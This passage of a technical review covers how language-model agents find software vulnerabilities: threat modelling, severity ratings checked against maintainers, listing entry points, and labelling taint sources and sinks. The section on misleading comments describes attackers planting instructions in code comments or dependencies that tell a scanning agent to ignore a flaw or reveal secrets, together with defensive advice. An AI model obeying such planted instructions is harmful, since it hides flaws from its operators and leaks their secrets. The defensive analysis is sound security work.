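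On its first run, this process found a real flaw in Outline, a program for sharing documents. Someone who could only edit a document could give a whole group administrator rights over it, because the code checked for permission to update the document instead of permission to manage its users. In another case, the model found that users with read-only access could duplicate a document, but rejected the issue because they could already copy and paste the text.

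GitHub published results from running GPT-5-series models on more than 40 repositories, mostly multi-user web applications. The models suggested 1,003 issues and marked 139 as vulnerabilities. Removing duplicates left 91, which GitHub's researchers checked by hand. They could not reproduce 20, rejected 52 as too minor and kept 19, so 78% of the findings were real in some sense but only 21% were worth reporting.

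The researchers saw no hallucinations among the 20 false positives. Many depended on circumstances outside the code, such as protections in web browsers, and in others the model had missed one of several login checks. Some of the 52 minor findings required a malicious administrator during installation, even though the prompts included an instruction to avoid unrealistic attacks. A filtering task added later removed about half of the minor findings, along with a couple of borderline ones that GitHub had reported.

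GitHub concludes that models are good at threat modelling. The Outline examples support this, but the figures don't measure it directly, because GitHub did not compare them with runs that skipped the four tasks or count the entry points the model missed. Desktop applications gave the most trouble because it was often unclear whether other programs on the user's machine should count as trusted, and the application's source may not settle this.

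### Attackers who already hold the power they gain

Anthropic's earlier scans with Mythos Preview used a much simpler scaffold. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability in the program. The model first ranked files from 1 to 5, giving the top rank to code such as parsers of raw internet data. At the end, another agent checked whether each report was "real and interesting". These steps involve some judgement about attackers, but none records what an ordinary user or administrator can already do.

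Two of the resulting reports show how this can go wrong. Temporal Server runs long business processes for separate groups of users. Mythos described an attacker who could take over processes belonging to other groups, and rated the flaw critical. Temporal's maintainers rated it low, at 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker must already control a group that holds a privileged internal credential. Mythos also rated a flaw in the storage server MinIO critical. MinIO's maintainers rated it medium, because an attacker needs the root credential for the whole cluster and gains only read access.

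Both cases come from a review by the security company Echo. Echo took the 27 Claude Mythos findings that had CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities, and compared the model's severity ratings with independent CVSS scores and the maintainers' own assessments. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, reports that 14 of the 27 findings had a severity mismatch, and that Mythos's rating was too high in 13 of those. Only one of its eight critical ratings held up. The review is part of a larger study which, according to Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster*, combines data from Echo's platform, a survey and the histories of nearly 40,000 published vulnerabilities, but the severity comparison covers only the 27 findings.

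Anthropic's figures look very different.

| Sample | Who checked the rating | Findings | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, April 2026 | Contractors hired by Anthropic | 198 | 89% |
| Anthropic's dashboard, November 2026 | Security firms working with Anthropic | 1,868 | 88% |
| Echo's review, reported September 2026 | Maintainers and independent scorers | 27 | 48% |

Echo's sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% interval for its agreement rate runs from 31% to 66%. The larger share of critical ratings in its sample doesn't explain much of the gap either. On Anthropic's dashboard, the firms kept 170 of the model's 302 critical ratings (56%) and 1,079 of its 1,128 high ratings (96%). At those rates, Echo's mix of ratings would produce about 22 matches out of 27, compared with the 13 that Echo found.

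Who checks the ratings probably matters more. Anthropic notes that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that the model does not have when it rates a flaw. The Temporal and MinIO maintainers knew what privileges an attacker would already need. Outside firms take some of this context into account, and in the dashboard's data, when they disagreed with the model's rating, they lowered it three times out of four.

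Selection also raises Anthropic's figures. Carlini and colleagues sent contractors only the most severe bugs, and the dashboard comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, with priority for severe ones. Anthropic's earlier update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives a broader count. Of 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical, reviewers judged 1,587 valid but confirmed only 1,094 (62%) as high or critical. The other 493 valid findings had no confirmed rating at those levels, yet the November comparison contains only 57 findings that firms moved below high, so it apparently omits most of the downgraded ones. The 62% figure is therefore a better guide than 88% or 89% to how far to trust a "high" or "critical" label from the model.

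Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines true positives to include real bugs that maintainers won't fix, for example because a bug falls outside the project's threat model. The dashboard's 94.2% true-positive rate therefore does not measure the share of findings in which an attacker crosses a trust boundary.

curl's maintainers applied a stricter test to reports from Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a service that sends findings to participating projects without human review. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), they decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Those 34 may be an unrepresentative sample, because projects often keep serious reports private until they have a fix.

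### Comments and documents that mislead

The repository is itself an input to the agent, and some of its text may come from people the agent's operator has no reason to trust. A comment that an earlier function has checked a length may be an honest mistake, or outdated because someone changed that function. An agent that accepts the comment will mark the value as safe and may never look at the code below the comment.

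Czarniak advises security teams to treat the whole codebase as untrusted, because an attacker may hide instructions to an agent in comments or third-party dependencies. The instructions might tell the agent to ignore a flaw or reveal secrets from the machine it runs on. Czarniak recommends filtering the input, even for scans of a company's own code, and running agents in isolated containers with few privileges.

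These measures limit the damage but don't correct a false belief about an input. The agent also has to check each statement about safety against the code. It can accept a maintainer's decision, stated in the security policy, that attacks by administrators are out of scope. But if the policy also states that only administrators can reach an interface, the agent should check the login code and the socket's permissions. Its operator can also rerun the analysis on a copy of the code without comments. If the agent then labels an input untrusted that it had labeled trusted, the first verdict may have relied on a comment, and someone should look for the missing check.

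## Listing the entry points in a codebase

Once an attacker model defines who may send what to a program, the reviewer has to list every place in the code where that input arrives. Later analysis covers only the entry points on this list, so a reviewer who traces data from nine of a program's ten entry points will usually miss any flaw reachable only through the tenth.

### How entry points appear in code

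A web framework, the operating system or a loop over a table of functions usually calls a program's entry points, so the program's own code rarely calls them by name. The best evidence that a function is an entry point is therefore usually the code that registers it.

| Kind | What registers it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Web route | A decorator above the function, or a routing file | A path split across files, or a route that the program adds at run time |
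| Network command | A table that matches command numbers to functions | Handlers with ordinary names, and macros that build the table |
| File loader | A registry that matches formats to decoders | Plugins that add formats at start-up |
| Inter-process message (IPC) | An interface definition, which lists the messages a program accepts | Receiving code that exists only after a build |
| System call | A macro that defines the call | The macro builds the function's name, so a text search for that name fails |
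| Device control | A structure whose fields point to the driver's functions | A second table below the first, or command numbers that the driver alters |

Simple web routes are easy to spot. In Flask, a Python framework, the line `@app.route("/fetch")` sits directly above the function that answers the request. Larger applications often split the path. *MASTOR* (2026), a system that generates tests for web services, has to deal with Java programs in which a parent class holds the first part of the path and a child class holds the rest. A reader who sees only the child class gets the path wrong and may also miss a login rule that covers everything under the parent's path.

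Many file loaders choose a decoder from the file's first bytes and ignore its name, so an upload called `photo.png` can reach the decoder for a different format. For these loaders, every decoder in the registry belongs on the list of entry points, including those for formats that nobody has used in years.

Dispatch tables defeat the most obvious searches. Suppose the file-sharing server from the first section handles its network commands like this:

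```c
#define CMD(op, fn, login)  [OP_##op] = { fn, login }

static const struct command commands[] = {
    CMD(LOGIN,  check_login,   0),
    CMD(FETCH,  handle_fetch,  1),
    CMD(UPLOAD, handle_upload, 1),
    CMD(STATUS, refresh_index, 0),
};

int handle_request(struct conn *c, struct buf *msg)
{
    unsigned op = read_byte(msg);
    if (op >= ARRAY_LEN(commands) || !commands[op].fn)
        return -1;
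    if (commands[op].login && !c->user)
        return -1;
    return commands[op].fn(c, msg);
}
```

The table shows that the STATUS command passes the client's message to `refresh_index`. The 0 in the last column means that the command needs no login, so a remote stranger can use it. Text searches can miss this entry point. A search for functions with "handle" in their names misses `refresh_index`, and a search for calls to `refresh_index` finds none because the last line of `handle_request` calls whichever function the table holds. A search for `OP_STATUS` finds only the list of command numbers because the macro assembles that name from two pieces.

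A call graph can have the same gap. If the analyser doesn't work out what `commands[op].fn` may point to, it draws no line from `handle_request` to the four functions, and everything below them looks unreachable. (By the first section's definition, only `handle_request` is an entry point here. Most tools also list the functions in the table, because each one takes a different command from the client, and the rest of this section does the same.)

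### Rules, searches and exploring agents

The three main ways to build the list of entry points are to apply fixed rules for each framework, to search the source for registrations, and to have an agent explore the repository and report what it finds.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OOPS*, compared rules with two ways of using a model on web services. They took 12 services in five programming languages and had two experts list each service's endpoints, meaning each combination of a path and a request type. Their own tool, OOPS, puts the model in a fixed workflow:

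1. The model checks each file name and skips files that look irrelevant, such as unit tests.
2. It reads each remaining file and lists path fragments with their handlers, repeating until it finds no more.
3. Where a handler is in another file, an agent finds that file.
4. The model receives the linked files in order and joins the fragments, so that `/a`, `/c` and `/f` in three files become `/a/c/f`.

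One baseline was the same model, GPT-5 mini, with the same tools for listing, reading and searching files, but free to explore as it chose. A third system, Respector, uses no model. It has about 90 hand-written rules for one Java framework and 70 for another, so the fairest comparison is on the four Java services it can handle. These averages come from the per-service results.

| Method | Precision, four Java services | Recall, four Java services | Recall, all 12 services |
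|---|---|---|---|
| Respector's fixed rules | 98.9% | 96.4% | Java only |
| OOPS, model reads file by file | 98.7% | 96.4% | 98.5% |
| Agent that explores freely | 80.8% | 32.3% | 54.7% |

The rules did as well as the model workflow on frameworks they covered. Both missed the same login endpoint in a service called Ur-Codebin. The service registers this endpoint by calling `setFilterProcessesUrl`, so there is no annotation to find. Missing a login endpoint is serious because it has to accept input from unauthenticated users. Rules can also fail on a framework they nominally support. ExpressO, a rule-based tool for JavaScript, found every endpoint in one service but only 21% of those in another.

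The free agent did badly because it often stopped after reading only some of the files and wrote its list from those. It found 86% to 100% of the endpoints in four services that keep their routes in a few files, but its recall fell as low as 12.5% elsewhere. GPT-5 mini was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger one might keep going for longer. But the OOPS workflow got nearly complete lists from the same model by not leaving it to decide when to stop. A quick way to check an agent's list for this problem is to use the log to find source files that the agent never opened.

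Other tools mix the methods. *LRASGen* (2025) selects files using text patterns for each framework, then asks a model to list the endpoints in them, so a file that matches no pattern never reaches the model. According to Vulnhuntr's developer in Help Net Security's *Vulnhuntr*, the tool has a model read each file and decide whether the file handles remote input. Tellier and Vincent's method in *The Augmented Auditor* (2026) starts with a CodeQL map of the attack surface, checks it for gaps and adds models of entry points that CodeQL doesn't cover. They combine CodeQL with an agent because CodeQL gives the same answer on every run, while an agent without clear instructions "goes in every direction".

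A registration search also gives the same answer every time, but it finds only the kinds of registration that its author thought of. *The Linux IOCTL Census* (Bommarito, 2026) measured this on the Linux kernel's `ioctl` interface, which programs use to send commands to device drivers. The search looked for functions attached to the `ioctl` fields of certain registration structures and found 586 in 337 source files. Bommarito then collected 22 known flaws in `ioctl` code and found that the search had covered the relevant part of the kernel for all 22 but had listed the vulnerable function for only 7.

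Eight of the 15 misses were in graphics and video drivers, which keep their commands in a second table that shared kernel code reads. Another three were in terminal code that registers through a different structure. The last four were functions further down the call graph from a handler the search had found, so following the call graph could still have reached them. Counting those four, the search had the right starting point for 11 of the 22 flaws. Bommarito picked the flaws by hand, so neither 7 nor 11 out of 22 estimates the search's success rate across the whole kernel. The reasons for the misses are more useful than the score because each points to a pattern that the next version of the search should include.

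A model could supply such patterns. An agent might read how the graphics subsystem registers its commands in a table and write a query for that table, which an ordinary program would then run over every driver. This would use the model to interpret unusual code and leave the exhaustive search to ordinary software.

A complete list of handlers doesn't show who can use them. Of the 337 source files, Bommarito excluded 50 because a check in the code requires broad administrator rights, and another 6 because the kernel's threat model excludes unfinished drivers. An unprivileged user can reach at most the remaining 281, since the permissions on a device file may keep that user out even if the driver has no check. Two of the seven flaws the search found were in a driver protected this way, for test hardware, which in practice only root can open.

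### Models that work out kernel interfaces

Kernel fuzzing provides some of the best evidence on the effect of missing an entry point. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google's kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, needs a description of each system call, including which device to open, which command number to send and how to lay out the data. Without a description, it has little chance of getting past a driver's first checks. As late as December 2025, syzkaller's documentation stated that people wrote all the descriptions by hand.

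*KernelGPT* (Yang, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) used GPT-4 to write syzkaller descriptions. A pattern search first finds the structures that register each driver's and socket's functions. The model then reads the handler and works out the command numbers, the type of data each command takes, and which calls depend on the results of others. If the handler passes the work to a function the model hasn't seen, the model names that function and the scaffold supplies its code, for up to five rounds. Finally, syzkaller's tools check the description, and the model tries to repair any errors.

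The device mapper, a driver that manages virtual disks, shows why this is hard for fixed rules. Most drivers of its type put the device's name in a field called `name`, but this one uses `nodename`. It also strips part of the command number before looking it up. GPT-4 correctly identified the name and the command numbers, both of which SyzDescribe, a rule-based tool, got wrong. GPT-4's description led to the discovery of three new bugs in the driver.

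Of the 359 drivers and sockets active in the test kernel, 141 had missing descriptions. Yang and colleagues generated valid descriptions for 127 of these, 42 of them after repair. The new descriptions added 532 system calls (counting each device command separately) to the 3,903 that syzkaller already had. The work took 4.7 hours and cost $34. SyzDescribe generated valid descriptions for 20 of the 75 drivers among the 141, and it doesn't support sockets.

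A "valid" description here is mainly one that has the right form, so the researchers also checked 45 drivers by hand. The model had missed no commands in 42 of them. The other three drivers passed commands on through further functions, sometimes several in a row. Of the 313 commands in the sample, 3 had a wrong number and 9 had a wrong data type. This is strong evidence that even an old model could read a dispatch routine, but it doesn't show that the model could find one, because the pattern search had already done that.

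Fuzzing with the new descriptions found 24 previously unknown bugs, 21 of which kernel developers confirmed. Neither syzkaller's existing descriptions nor SyzDescribe's exposed any of them. Seventeen were in drivers or sockets that had no description, although Google's automated fuzzing had long been running kernels with that code. The other seven were in code that was only partly described. For example, syzkaller's description of the RDS network socket covered receiving messages but not sending them, so fuzzing missed an out-of-bounds array access in the sending code.

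*Symbolon* (2026) uses a model trained to rewrite kernel code so that SyzSpec, a tool that infers interface descriptions, can analyse it more easily. The new descriptions raised code coverage on 7 of 10 targets and the number of distinct crashes from 12 to 18 in a day of fuzzing. A longer run found 21 bugs missing from Google's public fuzzing reports. However, Nogikh and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Fuzzing with Syzkaller*, report that fuzzers struggle to reach deeply nested kernel code even with an exact description of the interface.

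### Google's discovery and enrichment agents

*Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (Google Cloud, 2026) describes Mandiant's scaffold, which lists entry points in a separate step before it looks for flaws. An Explorer agent first identifies the kind of program, reads any documentation and marks folders to skip, such as those with unit tests. Specialist agents then study areas such as login and routing, and another agent combines their notes into a threat model. A consultant must approve the model before the analysis continues.

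Discovery agents using Gemini Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, then go through every remaining file in parallel. They extract entry points, such as web routes and listeners for messages from other programs, and the places in each one where user input appears. The agents also receive rules written by Mandiant's consultants, including the usual ways of defining entry points in each framework.

Each selected entry point gets its own Enrichment agent, which searches the rest of the codebase for relevant code, such as permission checks, sanitisers and the conditions under which a request reaches the function. The Enrichment agent then chooses the next step, which may be an agent that examines who can use the entry point, an agent that follows its data, or both.

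Like OOPS, this design ensures that every file in scope is read, so it avoids the early stopping that hurt the free agent. Its weak point is code that makes sense only alongside another file. In the dispatch example, if `refresh_index` were in a different file from the table, a Discovery agent would see an ordinary function that takes a connection and a buffer. The Enrichment agents could connect the two files, but they start only from entry points already on the list. If the Explorer agent wrongly skipped a folder, the gap would be larger, and the consultant would have to notice the omission during the approval step.

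Google Cloud reports more than 100 critical vulnerabilities from two days of work on one company's stolen repositories, and 12 CVE numbers for flaws in other software. These results show that the whole system is useful, but they don't include a count of entry points found or missed. Mandiant tests the scaffold on private codebases with planted flaws that its consultants have confirmed are reachable. Those codebases would be a good test of the Discovery agents alone, if Mandiant published the scores.

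### OpenAnt, from 64,132 functions to 144

OpenAnt, an open-source tool from the security company Knostic, applies fixed rules first and uses models only on what passes them. In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) ran it on eight projects, including OpenSSL, the publishing system WordPress and the web framework Rails.

OpenAnt first parses the source, extracts every function and builds a call graph. It marks a function as an entry point if it has a route decorator, uses a typical request parameter such as `request.args`, or follows some other convention of its framework. The rules are also meant to cover command-line arguments and functions that read files. OpenAnt then searches the call graph breadth first from these entry points, marking every function they call directly or indirectly, and discards the functions it hasn't marked.

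A Claude Sonnet 4 agent then examines each remaining function, searching the codebase as needed, and places it in one of four classes: exploitable, unsafe but internal, a security control, or neutral. Only functions classed as exploitable go further, though "exposed" would be a more accurate label because no stage has yet checked for a specific flaw. Claude Opus 4 next analyzes what each of these functions does, where its input comes from and what could go wrong. The same model then takes the role of an attacker, tries several approaches and drops any finding that would harm only the attacker. Finally, OpenAnt tries to reproduce the remaining findings in a container.

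| After this step | All eight projects | OpenSSL | Rails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 64,132 | 15,232 | 13,818 |
| Walk from the entry points | 2,281 | 390 | 89 |
| Exposure classified by a model | 586 | 49 | 18 |
| Flagged as possibly vulnerable | 376 | 28 | 2 |
| Kept after attacker simulation | 190 | 3 | 2 |
| Reproduced | 144 | 1 | 1 |

The whole run cost $1,461. Classifying exposure took 73% of that, or about 47 cents for each function the walk kept. Korda and Evron estimate that the analysis would have cost about $23,700 without the filter, based on the median cost of classifying a function and the total of 64,132 functions. These figures give a saving of 94%, though they report more than 96%. The saving may well be larger, because the estimate leaves out the later stages.

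The attacker simulation fits some of the eight projects much better than others. It assumes a remote attacker who has only a web browser, with no administrator's password and no access to the server. That is reasonable for WordPress, but someone attacking OpenSSL would more likely use a custom program to send a malformed certificate or handshake message. Heartbleed depended on a client that gave a false length for its message. A normal browser doesn't let its user do that, so the model would have had to reject Heartbleed if it had followed its instructions strictly.

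OpenSSL kept 3 of its 28 flagged findings at this stage (11%), while the other seven projects together kept 187 of 348 (54%). Korda and Evron describe OpenSSL as one of the mature projects that yielded few findings. That is plausible, but the stage would also keep few findings if it assumed the wrong attacker. Rerunning it on the 28 findings with an attacker who can send arbitrary network data would help separate the two explanations and take little effort.

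### What is in the discarded 96%?

According to the paper's abstract, the filter cuts the amount of code to analyse by up to 97% "while preserving attack-relevant code". The evaluation supports only the claimed reduction, because it measures how many functions the filter removed but not how many of those an attacker could reach.

Rails gives the most reason for doubt, because it exists to process web requests, yet the filter discarded 99.4% of its functions. This is probably because applications built on Rails define the routes, so rules that look for routes find few in Rails itself. OpenSSL has a similar problem, because other programs call it. It also runs much of its code through tables of function pointers, and the paper doesn't explain how the walk follows those calls.

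Later stages are unlikely to recover a function discarded this way. The agent that classifies exposure may open it while studying another function, but no analysis starts from the discarded code. OpenAnt also attaches to each function the code of the functions it calls, up to three levels down, but this recovers nothing because the walk would already have kept those functions.

Korda and Evron decided against measuring the filter's recall, the share of publicly known vulnerabilities it keeps. They argue that OpenAnt looks for attacker-controlled data that reaches a dangerous operation, whereas many published CVEs concern missing limits, violated specifications or faulty logic spread over several components. They add that well-known flaws may have been in the models' training data, so models could recognise them without any analysis.

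Both are fair objections to scoring the whole tool, but neither applies to the filter. The filter uses no model, so it has no training data to remember. And a tester can leave out flaws of the kinds that OpenAnt doesn't look for. A suitable check would go as follows:

1. For each project, collect past vulnerabilities in which outside data reached a dangerous operation.
2. Restore the last version of the code before each fix, and find the function that contained the flaw.
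3. Run only the parser and the filter, and record whether that function survives.
4. For every function lost, establish whether the rules missed the entry point or the call graph missed a call.

The fourth step made Bommarito's test of the `ioctl` search useful. The check would need no model calls, and 60 flaws would be enough for a first estimate. If the filter kept 57 of them, its recall would be 95%, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 98%. Results for each project would matter more than the average, since a filter that works on web applications could fail badly on libraries.

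Known flaws come disproportionately from code that people have already examined, so a tester should also draw a random sample from the 61,851 discarded functions and look for a path from an attacker to each. If none of 300 sampled functions were reachable, as many as 1% of the discarded functions could still be. That would be about 620 functions across the eight projects, compared with only 2,281 that the walk kept.

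If the filter keeps an unnecessary function, OpenAnt spends about 47 cents classifying it, and the model can then reject it. Missing an entry point adds no cost to the run, but nothing in the output shows that it was missed. At the rates in the evaluation, a looser filter that kept twice as many functions would bring the total cost to at most about $2,900, still far below $23,700.

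## Labelling sources and sinks for a taint analyser

A taint analyser reports a flow only if it starts at a labelled source and ends at a labelled sink. A list of entry points shows where outside data arrives, but the labels must also specify which parameter or return value holds that data and which operations could do harm with it. If an input is unlabelled, the analyser reports no flows from it, just as it would if the code handled that input safely.

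*IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) gives an example from cron-utils, a Java library for handling schedules. Its `isValid` function checks a string that may come from a user. If the string is malformed, the library copies it into an error message and passes the message to `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate`, a function in another library that evaluates any expressions the message contains. An attacker who supplies the string can therefore run code. CodeQL can follow the string to that function, but it missed the flaw because its specification lacked the source and sink labels.

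People write most of these labels by hand. CodeQL includes hand-written specifications for more than 360 popular Java library modules, but these cover only part of what real projects use. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) reports that even a "hello world" program in Java can depend on 3,000 classes. Libraries also change, and companies write their own. Chow and colleagues point out that someone has to update CodeQL's JavaScript libraries by hand whenever a missing or spurious source is found.

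Labelling sources also requires different knowledge from labelling sinks. CodeQL's JavaScript queries for command injection and path traversal (escaping from a permitted folder) share one list of sources but have different sinks, because a sink label depends on the kind of flaw. A library's documentation often gives enough information to label a sink. Labelling a source requires knowing which values an attacker controls in a particular program, which the documentation rarely shows.

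### Labels learned from other people's code

Before language models, researchers tried to infer labels from how programmers use libraries. If untrusted data often passes through a known sanitiser before reaching an unlabelled function, that function is probably a sink, since programmers would otherwise have little reason to clean the data. InspectJS applies this idea to JavaScript and gives each candidate sink a score between 0 and 1.

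The statistics alone can be misleading, because programs often sanitise request data and then print it with `console.log`, which fits the pattern but isn't a sink. InspectJS therefore also compares the code around each candidate with the code around known sinks, and lowers its score if they differ.

Dutta and colleagues tested InspectJS with three CodeQL queries, on ten unseen projects for each. It predicted 16,588 new sinks, and a CodeQL engineer accepted 679 of them, about 4%. In a second test, they added predicted sinks to old versions of the queries. This recovered 87% of the alerts that CodeQL's later, improved queries produced, but with about nine spurious alerts for each one recovered. InspectJS was still useful for finding gaps in the hand-written labels, and CodeQL's maintainers accepted several of its suggestions. However, it inferred only sinks and needed existing labels to learn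 from.

### How IRIS labels a project

IRIS replaces the statistics with a language model's knowledge of libraries. The user supplies a Java project and one weakness class, such as path traversal.

1. CodeQL lists the external library functions that the project calls and the parameters of the project's own public functions.
2. The model labels these candidates for the chosen weakness class. It can mark an external function as a source or a sink, and a parameter of the project's own functions as a source. For the project's own functions, it also sees the readme file and documentation comments.
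3. The scaffold converts the labels to CodeQL's format and inserts them into a query template that Li and colleagues wrote for that weakness class. They replace CodeQL's own labels.
4. CodeQL runs the query and returns the paths from sources to sinks.
5. The model reviews each path, with the code around both ends and the lines in between, and gives an explanation followed by a verdict. If it blames a wrong label, IRIS can also discard other paths that depend on that label.

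In cron-utils, the new labels produced eight paths. The review removed five, and the remaining three included the real flaw. But in the published example, GPT-4 marked the path as vulnerable even though its explanation described that conclusion as speculative without evidence that anything executes the error message.

Li and colleagues tested IRIS on CWE-Bench-Java, their own collection of 120 known flaws in 120 Java projects, which average 300,000 lines of code. IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 of the flaws and CodeQL found 27. The average false discovery rate was 84.8% for IRIS and 90.0% for CodeQL. These rates are upper bounds, because they count every reported path that misses the known flaw as false, even if it leads to a different real flaw. When Li and colleagues checked 50 random IRIS alarms by hand, 27 showed a potential attack, so the false discovery rate in that sample was 46%.

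GPT-4 is long out of date, and so are these totals. But Li and colleagues also swapped the two kinds of label separately, and that result is still informative. A later section covers how IRIS and LLMDFA, both described below, did in an independent comparison.

| Source labels from | Sink labels from | Known flaws found, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | CodeQL | 27 |
| GPT-4 | CodeQL | 36 |
| CodeQL | GPT-4 | 24 |
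| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 55 |

Better sinks did not help without better sources, probably in part because of the attacker model. The benchmark consists of libraries, which receive untrusted data through the parameters of their public functions. IRIS lets the language model label those parameters as sources, whereas CodeQL's defaults focus on remote sources. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a more suitable assumption about the attacker, which a person built into the first step, rather than from GPT-4's judgement of individual functions.

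The scoring doesn't test that judgement directly either. A flaw counts as found if any reported path passes through code that the developers later fixed, whether or not an attacker controls the start of the path. The judgement matters for one of four new flaws that IRIS found, in the data storage system Alluxio. GPT-4 labelled the input of `restoreFromCheckpoint` as a source, and someone with permission to restore the database could use a ZIP file to write outside the intended folder. This is a vulnerability if the permission isn't meant to allow writing files anywhere on the server, but IRIS has no step that establishes what the permission should allow.

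### One label too many and one too few

Suppose an agent labels the file-sharing server from the first section for path traversal, with the logged-in user as the attacker. Three of the server's functions open or write files:

```c
int handle_fetch(struct conn *c, struct buf *msg)
{
    struct table *req = parse_fields(msg);
    const char *name = get_field(req, "name");
    return send_file(c, join(c->user->dir, clean_name(name)));
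}

int open_log(struct table *config)
{
    return open_file(get_field(config, "log_path"));
}

int save_thumbnail(struct image *img)
{
    const char *title = image_title(img);  /* from an image library */
    return write_file(join(thumb_dir, title), shrink(img));
}
```

The agent correctly labels the path arguments of `send_file`, `open_file` and `write_file` as sinks. It then sees `get_field` in the request handler and labels its return value as a source. This label is too broad, because the server also uses `get_field` to read its configuration file, which only root can change. If the server reads 40 settings this way and each reaches three file operations on average, the analyser reports 120 false paths, including the one in `open_log`. Li and colleagues saw the same problem on a larger scale, with a few hundred labels sometimes producing thousands of paths. The agent should instead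 label the result of `parse_fields`, which handles only messages from clients.

The agent also gives `image_title` no label. This function returns the title stored inside an uploaded image, which the logged-in user controls. But the function's name doesn't suggest that its data comes from outside, the server reads the image from disk, and the library is compiled code that the analyser can't read. The analyser therefore finds no source that leads to `write_file` and misses a real flaw. A title containing path segments such as `../` could make the server write outside the thumbnail folder.

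An over-broad label is easy to spot in the output because many paths start at the same function. To find a missing label, a reviewer can list the sinks that no reported path reaches and work backwards from each. In `save_thumbnail`, this leads directly to `image_title`, whose return value the reviewer can then look up.

For `handle_fetch`, the analyser also needs a label that marks `clean_name` as a sanitiser. IRIS doesn't prompt its model for sanitiser labels, so a tool built the same way would probably report this flow and rely on the path review to reject it.

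### LLMDFA and labels from examples

IRIS queries a language model about every candidate function in a project. *LLMDFA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a description of the sources and sinks and a few example programs in which a person has marked them. The model writes a small program, called an extractor, that searches the structure of the code for similar sources and sinks. LLMDFA runs the extractor on the examples and has the model correct it until it finds every marked place and nothing else. It can then reuse the extractor on any amount of code at almost no cost, even if the code doesn't compile.

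On the Juliet test suite, a large set of small artificial programs, all four models tested wrote extractors that found every source and sink without a mistake. Asking a model to pick out the sources and sinks itself, instead of writing an extractor, led to many false positives. The rest of the analysis was less accurate, and with GPT-3.5, LLMDFA's recall was 92% for divide-by-zero errors, 92% for cross-site scripting and 78% for command injection.

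Wang and colleagues also tested LLMDFA on 39 real Android malware apps from TaintBench. On a sample of 80 known flows, LLMDFA with GPT-3.5 found 49 (61%), and 75% of the flows it reported were real. GPT-3.5 alone found 25% of the flows when it had to do the whole analysis from a prompt. But TaintBench specifies the sources and sinks for each app, so this test measures how well LLMDFA can find and connect sources and sinks that someone has already described.

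The main difference from IRIS is that LLMDFA's user has to know what an untrusted input looks like in the program. An extractor built from examples of network reads is unlikely to pick out `image_title`. IRIS does show the model that function, but the model has a much longer list to label and gets more labels wrong. On the scale of assistance from the ksmbd section, LLMDFA gets more help than IRIS, because a person has already partly specified which inputs are untrusted.

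### Can a program check the labels?

Even with correct labels, an analyser cannot connect a source to a sink if it loses track of the data between them. JavaScript programs often choose at run time which function to call, and they pass data through many small packages. SemTaint, the system in *Multi-Agent Taint Specification Extraction for Vulnerability Detection* (Ghebremichael, Vasan and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses several agents to identify sources and sinks, supply missing links in the call graph, and summarise how data passes through libraries.

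A model can get any of these wrong, so later designs try to check its answers. AdaTaint is meant to validate a model's labels against facts about the program. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (Lin, 2025) reports that AdaTaint achieved 84.3% precision and 75.4% recall on two sets of benchmark programs, compared with 62.1% and 71.3% for the underlying analyser alone. Without the model's labels, AdaTaint's recall fell to 67.5%.

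Lin's results deserve little weight. The method asks the model about each function with several prompts and takes a majority vote, which checks whether the model's answers agree but doesn't test them against the program. A trained classifier then filters the alerts. Lin claims an 11.2% improvement in recall over tools including CodeQL and Joern, another code-query tool, but the tables contain no results for either. They include a score for IRIS on C programs, but IRIS was built for Java, and Lin doesn't explain how it ran on C.

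Kishor and colleagues at Amazon Web Services have a much more convincing check, but it covers propagation rules instead of sources and sinks. A model first drafts rules for how data can move through a Go function, for example that a request's contents may end up in the log but not in the return value. A conventional program then lists every flow that these rules exclude and tries to prove each one impossible. If a function can return only fixed error messages, for instance, its return value can't carry data from the request. The program proved the model's rules correct for 93% of the methods they covered, across 97 sets of rules and six codebases. With the rules, a taint analyser could prove nine security properties on which it had previously run out of time. The proofs assume that the code avoids certain features, such as unsafe memory operations.

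Most source labels cannot be proved this way. The code determines whether data can move from a request to a log, but an outsider's control over the request can depend on how the software is installed, as with Rocket.Chat's account service.

### Agents that write whole queries

Besides labelling sources and sinks, a CodeQL query can define its own sanitisers and propagation rules, and can require, for example, that one operation happens after another. Several systems therefore have a model write the whole query.

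*QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent the public description of a known flaw and the code before and after the fix. The agent writes a query, and the scaffold runs it on both versions and returns the errors. This repeats for up to ten rounds. A query succeeds if it reports a path through the changed code in the vulnerable version and no such path in the fixed one.

QLCoder, using Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded for 94 of 176 known flaws in Java projects (53%). Each query took about an hour and cost $2.90 on average. The agent relied heavily on tools that helped with CodeQL's syntax and documentation. On a sample of 20 flaws, removing the syntax tool cut the success rate from 50% to 25%. But letting the agent compile and run queries freely made it perform worse, because it overused these slow operations.

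On 130 flaws that all three tools could attempt, QLCoder's queries found 80%, IRIS found 35% and CodeQL found 20%. The comparison favours QLCoder, which had seen the description and fix for each flaw, while the other two had to search without them. Three of QLCoder's four authors also built IRIS, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. QLCoder is naturally suited to looking for the same mistake elsewhere, and one of its queries led to two previously unknown bugs in two other projects. Its success rate shows little about whether an agent can identify untrusted inputs in new code. As with IRIS, a query can also pass the test even if no attacker controls its source.

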